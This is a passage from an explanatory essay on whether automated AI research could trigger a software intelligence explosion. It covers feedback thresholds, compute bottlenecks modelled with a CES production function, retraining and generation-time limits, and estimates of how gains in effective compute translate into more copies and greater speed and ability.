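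The feedback can therefore sustain itself only if a gain of 4.5 points at least doubles the productivity of AI research, which is about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would meet this condition if switching to it made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual increase seems to be about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is equivalent to a compounded gain of about 9% for each of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is probably too high. It also covers the engineers' own work, which is only part of what research requires.

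By this estimate, doubling efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as productive. Research would need to become twice as productive for the next doubling to come as quickly. AI would still speed up research, but each further gain would take longer unless people added researchers or compute.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast efficiency has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to tenfold a year for all kinds of software progress. With the other figures unchanged, tenfold growth would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, and the current feedback would already meet it. Growth of 1.5-fold would raise the threshold to about 42%.

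The 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and the effect is probably increasing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

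Two of the paper's authors later called its calibration "very loose" in a note for METR. They thought a shortage of data or compute might end an acceleration early, but did not find the evidence overwhelming. They could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### When diminishing returns win

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. Jones's equation already assumes that ideas get harder to find, so this trend doesn't by itself show that a software takeoff would slow down. The disagreement is about whether the supply of AI researchers would grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty.

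AI might be much better at some kinds of research than others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which AI quickly improves one part of the software while another part stays the same. As happens when engineers speed up only one step of a program, the unchanged part soon accounts for most of the compute used, and progress nearly stops unless AI learns to improve that part too.

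They expect AI to make faster progress on work it can check with little compute, such as making a model run faster, than on work that requires testing new network designs. Even on the NanoGPT speedrun, where checking takes little compute, METR's agents soon stopped finding large improvements.

An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at work that requires long experience or data it cannot easily produce. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than one across all abilities.

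*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly each gain speeds up the next with how quickly research gets harder, and finds that growing difficulty can end a period of acceleration. It also finds that when several organizations share their improvements, their combined progress can accelerate even if none could sustain acceleration alone. A company that kept its discoveries secret during a sprint would lose some of this advantage.

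According to Davidson and Houlden, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an acceleration from software alone would last beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden expect it to last for at least several. One order of magnitude corresponds to between six and seven labor doublings, which would take about four months if r starts at 0.6 and falls.

Progress outside AI software could partly offset the diminishing returns. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors whose discoveries help one another. Automation also increases economic output, which pays for more research. In a simulation based on recent trends, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. This feedback would be too slow to add much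 to a sprint lasting a few months, but it could help progress speed up again after the software gains start to run out.

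## What slows the process when hardware is fixed

In a software sprint, an AI company could multiply its AI researchers but not the chips on which they test their ideas. Davidson and Houlden's growth model assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for the missing compute. If it can't, there is a limit to how fast progress can go, however many AI researchers the company adds. Training each new AI also takes time, and some experiments take weeks however clever the researchers are.

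### The top speed of research on fixed chips

Researchers often can't tell from theory whether a new training method will work, so they try it, and each trial uses compute. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers and the same chips, each researcher would have a thousandth of the compute. Economists describe such situations with a production function, a formula that gives the output from a combination of inputs. One common type has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

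Y = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)C^ρ]^(1/ρ).

As in Davidson and Houlden's model, L is labor, C is compute for experiments and α is the weight of labor. Y is the pace of software progress. L, C and Y all equal 1 before AI takes over the research. The substitution parameter ρ measures how easily labor and compute can replace each other. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes Davidson and Houlden's L^α × C^(1−α). If ρ is negative, labor and compute are complements, and a shortage of either limits progress.

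The chips don't change, so compute (C) stays at 1. When ρ is −0.2, multiplying labor (L) by 100,000 reduces L^ρ from 1 to 0.1. As labor grows without limit, L^ρ approaches 0 and the pace (Y) approaches (1 − α)^(1/ρ). If labor and compute have equal weight, that limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times the original pace.

The cap is very sensitive to ρ. Economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). These values give caps between about 2 and 100. The table shows how much progress speeds up with different amounts of labor, at equal weights.

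| ρ | 1,000 times the labor | 100,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 4.9 times | 5.5 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 20 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 18 times | 66 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 32 times | 316 times | no limit |

### One order of magnitude or several

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett have doubts about a software-only takeoff because they think the need for data from experiments would limit it. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they consider such a takeoff about as likely as not if researchers' effort is the only input to research. They note that, of the fields they compare, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They also point out that programming libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of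 the work of research without dramatically speeding it up.

Erdil and Barnett use an estimate from American factories to judge how strongly labor and compute depend on each other. In those factories, the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is about 0.7. The elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ is about −0.4. They conclude that a software-only acceleration would stall before efficiency had improved by one order of magnitude (OOM), but they call their evidence low-quality and don't rule out that AI research is an exception.

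Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's reply, wasn't sure how they had reached that figure, but the growth model gives a similar one. Suppose a company has unlimited AI researchers from the first day, so research effort is always at its maximum. Improvements still get harder to find, and with Davidson and Houlden's β of 0.25, each doubling of software takes 1.19 times as long as the last. If software doubled every three months before the sprint and the cap is 5.7, a tenfold gain in training efficiency takes about six months and a thousandfold gain takes seven years. With a cap of 32, those gains take about one month and 15 months.

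Davidson expects the cap in AI research to be much higher than factory data suggest. Those data come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital changed by about a factor of two, while a sprint would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median employee. Estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to 0 over longer periods. Charles Jones suggested that this is because firms eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. That may take people years, but fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks.

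AI researchers could also learn more from each hour of chip time by testing ideas on smaller models, choosing experiments more carefully and stopping unpromising runs early. If better algorithms made training twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that some algorithmic progress requires no experiments.

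A skeptic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs are informative enough. More efficient algorithms don't let a company run more of these experiments if it uses the efficiency gains to make its largest models more capable. Davidson replies that such experiments have become scarcer over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's stock of chips, yet software progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence that they aren't indispensable. But the number of researchers also grew rapidly over that decade, which may have hidden part of the effect of having fewer large experiments.

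Davidson thinks that a cap below 10 is implausible and that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. On this view, a shortage of compute matters little at the start of a sprint but a great deal after a few OOMs. The two ends of that range give different results fairly early, though. With a thousand times the labor, progress is 10 times as fast at −0.2 and 32 times as fast at 0. Davidson puts the chance of gaining at least 5 OOMs of effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10% to 40%.

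### Evidence from AI companies' budgets

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity at AI companies, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The paper assumes that a company buys the mix of people and compute that gets its research done at the lowest cost. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, the company buys more of it per employee, and the size of that response gives the elasticity. For example, if a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages raises compute per employee by 2%, the elasticity is 2.

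Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies increased their compute per employee by an even larger factor. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was 2.58. Any value above 1 means labor can replace compute without a cap, so a takeoff on fixed chips would be possible.

Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of experiments it could support, each near the size of the largest training runs. Because those runs kept growing, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace these experiments with people. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.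 At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same spending therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Sometimes they can, as most methods from the NanoGPT speedrun worked about as well on models twelve times larger. But the transformer's advantage over older networks was modest in small experiments and enormous at full scale.

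The data also have a serious gap, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that the news site The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments and puts training compute on both sides of the equation for the second estimate. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

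If the elasticity is below 1, progress can keep accelerating on fixed chips only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

Even an elasticity of exactly 1 would make a takeoff harder than many estimates suggest. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of spending on AI research. That gives labor a weight of one third, which divides the returns to research, r, by three when hardware is fixed. The central estimate of r falls from 1.89 to about 0.6 for language models and from 1.26 to about 0.4 for image recognition. Both are below 1, so progress would slow. The reduced figures leave out the benefit of more capable AI researchers, which doubled r in Davidson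 and Houlden's calculation.

Interviews with AI researchers suggest that compute is a weaker bottleneck than the CES formula implies. In a survey for *AI 2027*, described in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, researchers expected to progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. The CES formula with equal weights predicts a 68% slowdown if ρ is 0 and 72% if ρ is −0.2. If the researchers are right, ten times as many people, each with a tenth as much compute, would together progress six times as fast, provided they didn't duplicate work.

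With some further assumptions, the survey implied that an AI workforce 900 times as large as the human one would make software progress 21 times as fast. But a researcher who loses nine tenths of their compute can keep the most useful tenth of their experiments. After a 900-fold cut, they might not have enough left for even one useful experiment. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. The results would be much better evidence than guesses or company accounts.

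### Using part of each gain to train faster

When research speeds up, training can become the slowest part of the loop. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much this matters. Suppose that, ignoring training, software has to double five times before research becomes twice as fast. To make the whole loop twice as fast, the company must also halve its training time. It can do this by doubling training efficiency once more and using the gain to train an equally capable model on half the compute, instead of a more capable model on the same compute.

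The loop therefore becomes twice as fast after six doublings of software instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. If research sped up so sharply that one doubling would otherwise be enough, the company would need two, and acceleration would take twice as long. The calculation assumes that training can still use all the chips efficiently as runs get shorter. If it can't, the delay would be larger.

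When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulations, the results hardly changed.

| Progress within one year | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years' worth | 56% | 57% |
| At least ten years' worth | 17% | 19% |

In the middle case, software has to double 20 times before progress becomes twice as fast, and retraining raises this only to 21. The chances rise slightly with retraining, probably because when research slows down, a company can allow more time for training and use its efficiency gains to make models more capable, so overall progress slows less sharply.

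These simulations assume that training runs have already shortened by the time AI does all the research. Forethought also modeled a sudden start, in which training runs are still long at that point. The table shows how many months pass before software becomes infinite in this model.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
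|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the sprint two to four times as long in these cases. But companies may be able to start with much shorter training runs, since half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have completed a large training run within days. Companies can also improve running efficiency, prompts and tools without retraining.

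The AI Futures Project began simulating training runs explicitly in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that the change made the project's predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. One of the project's forecasters set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for sequential steps that the model might have left out.

### How short each generation would have to be

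In the growth model, software can become infinitely good by a definite date. Ho and Whitfill point out that the model also allows almost instant progress if the number of researchers rises fast enough. In reality, even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

Ord examines what happens when each round of self-improvement takes time. An AI then improves in steps instead of continuously, and any finite number of finite steps gives a finite result. Its intelligence could become infinite by a certain date only if it completed infinitely many rounds before then, which depends on how quickly the time per round shrinks.

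If every generation takes one month, only twelve fit into a year. Even if the AI squared its ability each time, its ability would still be finite at the end of the year.

If generation n takes 1/n months, the first takes a month, the second half a month and the third a third of a month. These times approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so only a finite number of generations can finish by any given date. That number can still be enormous, since it takes 12,367 generations to fill ten months and about 272 million to fill twenty.

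If generation n takes 1/2ⁿ months, the generations take a half, a quarter, an eighth of a month and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into one month. Even if each one added the same small amount of ability, total ability would become infinite.

Ord proves that growth becomes infinite at a definite date only if the generation times sum to a finite number and the gains sum to infinity. Larger gains can't compensate for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can take just seconds to redesign the code that gives it tools and instructions, but improving pretraining takes months, and developing a new technology for printing chips takes decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of gains quickly.

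A takeoff can be very large without infinite growth. If the shortest possible generation lasted a week, a year could hold 52 generations, and a 14% efficiency improvement in each would compound to a thousandfold gain. Ord also points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

Ord considers it plausible that each generation multiplies ability by about the same factor. A takeoff would then have four phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once generations are as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, growth slows as AI approaches a limit, which could come from its algorithms, its training data or weaknesses in the AI that started the process.

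A company can't tell from a few months of data whether growth will become infinite, because that depends on how gains and generation times behave at every later level of ability. Suppose some measure of ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continues, the measure rises about 310-fold in a year but is still finite at every date. Growth that is slow now could also become much faster later. Finding that r is above 1 over some period is therefore evidence of an explosion, but not proof, especially if the measurements are noisy and r is close to 1.

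How fast progress appears also depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players. Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. A measure can also become infinite without anything dramatic happening. If an AI stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, its average time between failures is infinite, but it has only reached 100% reliability on those tasks. Ord suggests that regulators might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, since these would show how close the process was to its minimum generation time.

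### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI has become central to AI development but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. His Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement* calls the process "lossy" because more of the effort is wasted as companies add agents and compute.

Progress slows partly because AI can automate only narrow kinds of work. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, but a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful or better at research. To build a leading model, researchers have to make many methods work together and balance many goals. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance. As a doctoral student, he saw great excitement about AutoML, software that searched for better network designs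 and settings, but it never changed his job.

Adding more agents also helps less and less. Copies of similar models tend to suggest similar ideas, and people have to direct the agents. One researcher may get a lot of value from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks every day.

Lambert uses Amdahl's law to illustrate the problem. The law describes the limit on the gain from speeding up only part of a program. If a share s of the work can't go any faster and the rest becomes n times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/(s + (1 − s)/n). When s is 10%, the job can never run more than 10 times as fast. This is the CES formula with ρ equal to −1 and s as the weight of compute. Using the law therefore means assuming a very strong bottleneck, in which researchers can't reorganize the work to rely less on the slow part.

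*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) applies similar reasoning to an AI that makes coding about 100 times as fast. Research teams would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next, which is why *AI 2027* predicted that such an AI would make progress only five times as fast. In Amdahl's formula, that means about a fifth of the work continues at its old speed.

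Lambert adds that people will still decide who gets a company's money and chips. Agents may control experiments costing less than a million dollars a day, but companies are unlikely to let them spend billions without supervision.

Some of this friction would disappear in a sprint that began with AI as capable as its designers, because the AI could set tasks for other agents, judge their results and manage the project. Lambert's argument would then depend mainly on whether thousands of copies could produce enough different ideas. To rebut it, researchers would have to show that larger teams of agents keep finding more improvements, that those improvements make whole models more capable, and that agents can invent new methods without human guidance. The evidence on invention is mixed. Agents failed to invent a training method as good as SDPO, but a Claude model found the core of a new algorithm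 for 3-SAT, a problem where researchers can check the answer with a proof.

Coding speed offers another test of Lambert's claim about friction. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, one AI Futures Project forecaster estimated that AI had made coding at leading companies about twice as fast, and that the extra speed was doubling every five months. At that rate, coding would be 20 times as fast as without AI after another 21 months. If Lambert is right, the trend should flatten before then, or the faster coding should have little effect on research.

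Training data could also slow the process. Companies currently improve models with internet text, examples from paid experts and software that people wrote. An AI that surpassed people would have to create better data than people had produced. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* concludes that this would slow a software takeoff but not stop it, partly because reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* gives much more weight to shortages of real-world data and experimental compute, and rejects the idea that software alone could suddenly make AI progress ten times as fast.

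### When lower speed means less distance

A cap on research speed would slow software progress but, given unlimited time, would not change how far software could improve. With constant research effort and β at 0.25, software in the growth model eventually improves as the fourth power of time, so it would continue toward its limits. Retraining and a minimum generation time also delay progress without lowering the final level.

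In a takeoff that lasts only months, a lower cap on the speed of progress reduces the total improvement, but less than proportionally. With unlimited researchers, a cap of 32 allows training efficiency to improve by about 2.8 orders of magnitude in the first year, and a cap of 5.7 allows about 1.4. Lowering the cap nearly sixfold only halves the orders of magnitude gained, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner.

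Other obstacles would limit how much the AI could improve, even if the takeoff lasted much longer. Some improvements may work only in training runs larger than the existing chips can complete. Some skills may require data that the AI can't produce, and it may be unable to invent some new approaches. Each of these obstacles would put some of the possible improvement out of reach until the AI had more hardware, more data or help from people.

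The longer a sprint takes, the more new hardware contributes to it. The stock of AI chips has recently grown by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. With a cap of 5.7, a thousandfold software gain would take seven years. At that rate of growth, new chips would add almost 3 orders of magnitude over the same period, about as much as the software.

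## What a thousandfold or millionfold gain would buy in ability

A developer can use a gain in effective compute to run more copies of its AI, make each copy think faster, or train a more capable model. Enough fast copies of a human-level AI could outproduce any research institute, even if no copy were smarter than a person. How far a takeoff goes past human ability therefore depends partly on how the developer divides the gain among these uses.

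### Copies, speed and quality

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that each tenfold gain from better software gives 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and an improvement in quality of about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs). The SD measures how widely ability varies within a profession. If ability follows a bell curve, someone 1 SD above the median is better than 84% of the profession, and someone 2 SDs above is better than 98%.

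These gains compound with each further factor of ten.

| | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 27 times | about 1,000 times |
| Speed | 2 times | 4 times |
| Quality | 3.6 SDs | 7.2 SDs |

Greenblatt expects an AI company that has just automated its research to run about 20,000 copies, each as good as the tenth-best AI researcher in the world and 50 times as fast. The factor of 50 comes from working around the clock (3 times), faster thinking (5 times), better coordination (2 times) and switching between cheap and expensive models as the task requires (2 times). These multiply to 60, which Greenblatt rounds down to 50. Together, the copies could do the work of a million researchers. After a millionfold gain, 20 million copies at 200 times human speed could do the work of 4 billion.

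The extra workers would speed up research by much less than the increase in their number. In Davidson and Houlden's growth model, the pace of software research rises with the number of copies to the power of 0.3 and with their speed to the power of 0.5. A thousand times as many copies, each running four times as fast, would therefore make research only about 16 times as fast, before accounting for improvements becoming harder to find. Any further speed-up would have to come from better researchers.

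To illustrate the gain in quality, Greenblatt imagines a profession of two million people whose best member is a little under 5 SDs above the median. The AI starts between 0.5 and 1 SD below that person. A thousandfold gain takes it to about 8 SDs above the median, and a millionfold gain takes it to about 11. Greenblatt thinks human ability probably reaches its limit at 7 to 9 SDs, at least without aggressive genetic engineering. On these figures, a thousandfold gain would make the AI about as able as the best researcher human biology allows, and a millionfold gain would take it clearly beyond that.

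### Where the estimate of quality comes from

The figure of 1.2 SDs is based mainly on a few comparisons between models. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and did about 1 SD better on exams that people also take, with gains from 0.5 SDs on the SAT to 1.9 on AP Calculus. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about 1 SD on the one before in competitive programming and a mathematics competition. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt thought it plausible that the previous step was a similar increase in compute.

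Data on human brain size give a higher estimate. People whose brains are 12% larger than average score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. Twenty successive increases of 12% make a brain about ten times as large, so a simple extrapolation gives 6 SDs for a tenfold increase in size. But developers usually train larger networks on more data, so ten times the compute makes a network only about three times as large, which lowers the estimate to 3 SDs per tenfold increase in compute. This may still overstate the effect of size, because people with larger brains may also be healthier or have fewer harmful mutations.

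Go supports the same conclusion. Between hours 15 and 40 of its training, a version of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. It gained about 1.9 SDs for less than three times the compute, or about 4 SDs per tenfold increase. Greenblatt suspects that this overstates the returns, because it compares two points in one run rather than two complete runs. Without the program's search before each move, the figure might be closer to 1 SD.

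Greenblatt reached a similar total by counting years of progress instead of compute. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers, a gap of about 3 SDs. If automated research then produces five years' worth of progress in one year, the AI improves by another two and a half times that gap, or 7.5 SDs. But AI would probably have already sped up research during those first two years. If they contained three years' worth of ordinary progress, the total would fall to 5 SDs.

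In all these estimates, a tenfold gain noticeably improves quality, but they don't establish by how much. A millionfold gain would add 3 SDs if each tenfold gain adds 0.5, which would leave the AI within the range of human variation, and 24 SDs if each adds 4. Nearly all the evidence comes from exams and games with clear answers, where an AI could improve faster than it does at research.

### From 30,000 experts to 30 million

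Davidson and Houlden used Greenblatt's conversion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Their takeoff starts with 30,000 AIs, each as able as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person. After a millionfold gain, there are 30 million superhuman AIs, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. The gap in ability between one of these AIs and the best human expert is about three times the gap between the best expert and a median one.

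This calculation relies on several judgments. Davidson and Houlden chose the starting speed as part of a definition meant to make the scenario concrete. A millionfold gain corresponds to six years of recent progress, and in their model the probability of that much progress within a single year is between 20% and 60%. They also assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI by as much as it has in recent years, even after AI has surpassed the people whose writing it learned from.

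The threefold lead is especially uncertain. Greenblatt estimates that the AI ends up about 6 SDs above the best people, which is three times the gap between the best and the median only if that gap is 2 SDs. The gap is 3 SDs in Greenblatt's example of an AI company and 5 SDs in the profession of two million, so the AI's lead would be 2 times the gap in the first case and 1.2 times in the second.

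Thirty million AIs running at 120 times human speed would do as much thinking as 3.6 billion people. If they shared the 7 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI's forecast implies for OpenAI at the end of 2026, each chip would have to run about 500 human-speed thinkers. Each thinker would have about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per second, one five-hundredth of a common estimate for the brain, and no chips would be left for experiments. Software that efficient is conceivable, since Steven Byrnes guesses that 10¹² FLOP per second is enough for a human-level mind. But the scenario requires the AI to be far smarter than people while using far less computation than the brain's estimated amount. A takeoff that began later would have more chips.

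Davidson and Houlden also offer a simpler comparison. By their count, AI took three years to go from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, the first model behind ChatGPT, and three more to reach o3. Effective compute grew about tenfold a year, so each step was a gain of about a thousandfold. GPT-2 could continue a piece of text but soon became incoherent, GPT-3.5 could hold a useful conversation, and o3 could solve hard competition problems. Another thousandfold gain would be a step of the same size, starting from an AI that matched top experts in every part of AI research.

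This yardstick avoids the guesswork about SDs, but it doesn't show what the next step would look like. Both earlier steps took AI through levels of ability that people had already reached, so developers had plenty of human work to train it on. Both steps also included new kinds of training. GPT-3.5 learned from people's ratings of its answers, and o3 learned to reason at length before answering.

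### Why the answer depends on the measure

Calling the two steps equal assumes a particular scale of ability, and researchers have not agreed on one. Chess programs have improved linearly in Elo but exponentially in their odds of winning, since a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1 and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. Ord therefore finds it unclear whether their progress has been steady or explosive.

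The apparent size of a gain in ability depends on the scale used to measure it. In 25 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero gained 1,600 Elo points, so the later version's odds of beating the earlier one were about 10,000 to 1. On Greenblatt's scale, the same improvement was 1.9 standard deviations.

Greenblatt compared two scales for ability beyond the human range: standard deviations and rank. On the rank scale, each tenfold gain moves an AI up about 20-fold, for example from the 200th-best researcher to the 10th-best. Once the AI is the best in the world, we can extend the scale by imagining more Earths and comparing the AI with the best person on any of them.

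The two scales give similar results near the top of the human range but very different ones beyond it. On the rank scale, an AI that starts as the 10th-best AI researcher would match the best person on 800 Earths after a thousandfold gain, and on about 6 million Earths after a millionfold gain. On the SD scale, an AI 8 SDs above the median would match the best person on about 800 million Earths, and one 11 SDs above would match the best person on more than 10²¹ Earths.

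The example of Go suggests that the rank scale understates the gain in ability. Greenblatt estimates that the best Go program developers could train with 10²⁵ FLOP would be 3 to 8 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute past the point where programs first beat the best human. Greenblatt expects that this program would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Comparisons with imagined Earths eventually stop being useful, because no number of Earths would contain a person whose brain exceeded what biology allows.

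The definition of intelligence is also disputed. As Ord explains, the AI researcher François Chollet defines it as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so a system that mastered many skills through enormous amounts of training might not count as very intelligent. An AI that could complete tasks like METR's, however long, might still be poor at learning continually, learning from few examples or producing original ideas.

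In a fast takeoff, one of the more useful measures of ability is how much compute an AI needs to make a discovery. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures skill at choosing and interpreting experiments this way. An AI that reaches an expert's result with half the experimental compute has a multiplier of 2. When the number of chips is fixed, doubling the multiplier does as much for those experiments as doubling the chips.

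But even here, whether progress is accelerating depends on the measure. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Someone who looked only at the multiplier would see a takeoff beginning, but the models' final scores on the same tasks show no acceleration and double about every 14.6 months.

### Where more effective compute may not help

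An AI could also remain worse than people at some kinds of work even if effective compute grew without limit. Ord gives two reasons. First, much recent progress came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and extra training may stop helping where nothing can reliably score an answer. Second, some skills depend on information that people rarely write down, such as how an experienced technician handles a delicate sample or what everyone in an office knows about a client. Even a highly intelligent AI could lack the information to do such work well.

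The conversion from compute to ability can also underestimate the takeoff. Davidson and Houlden think the most likely route to thirty years of progress in one year is a fundamentally new approach, which might give AI abilities that no practical amount of compute would have produced with the old methods.

Some problems limit even a perfect reasoner. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately extends a useful forecast by only about 20 days. A more intelligent reasoner could find better equations or better places to put the instruments, but it couldn't replace the missing measurements. People who react to a forecast, as traders do, can be just as hard to predict. And if several theories fit the existing data, even the best scientist has to run an experiment to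 choose between them.

A takeoff may also stop well before any of these limits, so Ord cautions against assuming that the resulting system would be close to omniscient or perfectly rational. Two takeoffs that started from different systems could end at different levels of ability.

Greenblatt accepts that extra ability may bring steeply diminishing returns in some fields, perhaps starting just above the human range, but AI research shows no sign of this within the human range. The best researchers at AI companies get much more out of their experiments than median ones, so a somewhat better researcher should be more productive still. Extrapolating by 6 standard deviations is much riskier, because that distance is larger than the gap between the median and the best person in a profession of two million.

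An AI that meets a limit in one field can often reach its goal by another route. If it can't predict a chemical reaction, it might choose a different one that it can. Greenblatt expects the AIs produced by a millionfold gain to greatly outcompete all of humanity wherever thinking is the main constraint. Greenblatt also gives them about a 50% chance of making technological progress within a year that is as transformative as advanced atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects atom by atom. That estimate includes the possibility that they would quickly find a way to build far more compute and use it to simulate experiments.

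A more capable AI might also need fewer experiments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on a test of working out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and it turned what it observed into compact logical rules. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves, but 62.7% when it had to rely on notes it had chosen to keep. The games are small artificial worlds and the comparison is with the median tester, not an expert, so the result shows only that the number of trials needed to learn something isn't fixed.

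### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics provides the best evidence that ability can exceed that of the best people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with known answers, and that it had helped solve long-standing open problems. A score of 98% leaves little room to measure further improvement, so open problems are now the more informative test.

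The most famous of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) briefly mentions a proof obtained with Claude in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, in 1859, and many of the best mathematicians of the next 167 years tried and failed to prove it. An AI only slightly more capable than the best people would be unlikely to produce both this proof and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within two months.

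The proofs don't show how much of the advantage comes from quality, though, because in mathematics running more copies can partly substitute for a better mind. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a one in 10,000 chance of success. A mathematician who makes ten serious attempts in a career will almost certainly fail, while an AI that makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With a proof checker, the AI can recognize a correct proof among thousands of failures.

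### Judging research in 2026

Without a checker, the AI would have to pick out the good attempt by judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals that researchers had scored with strong confidence and at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

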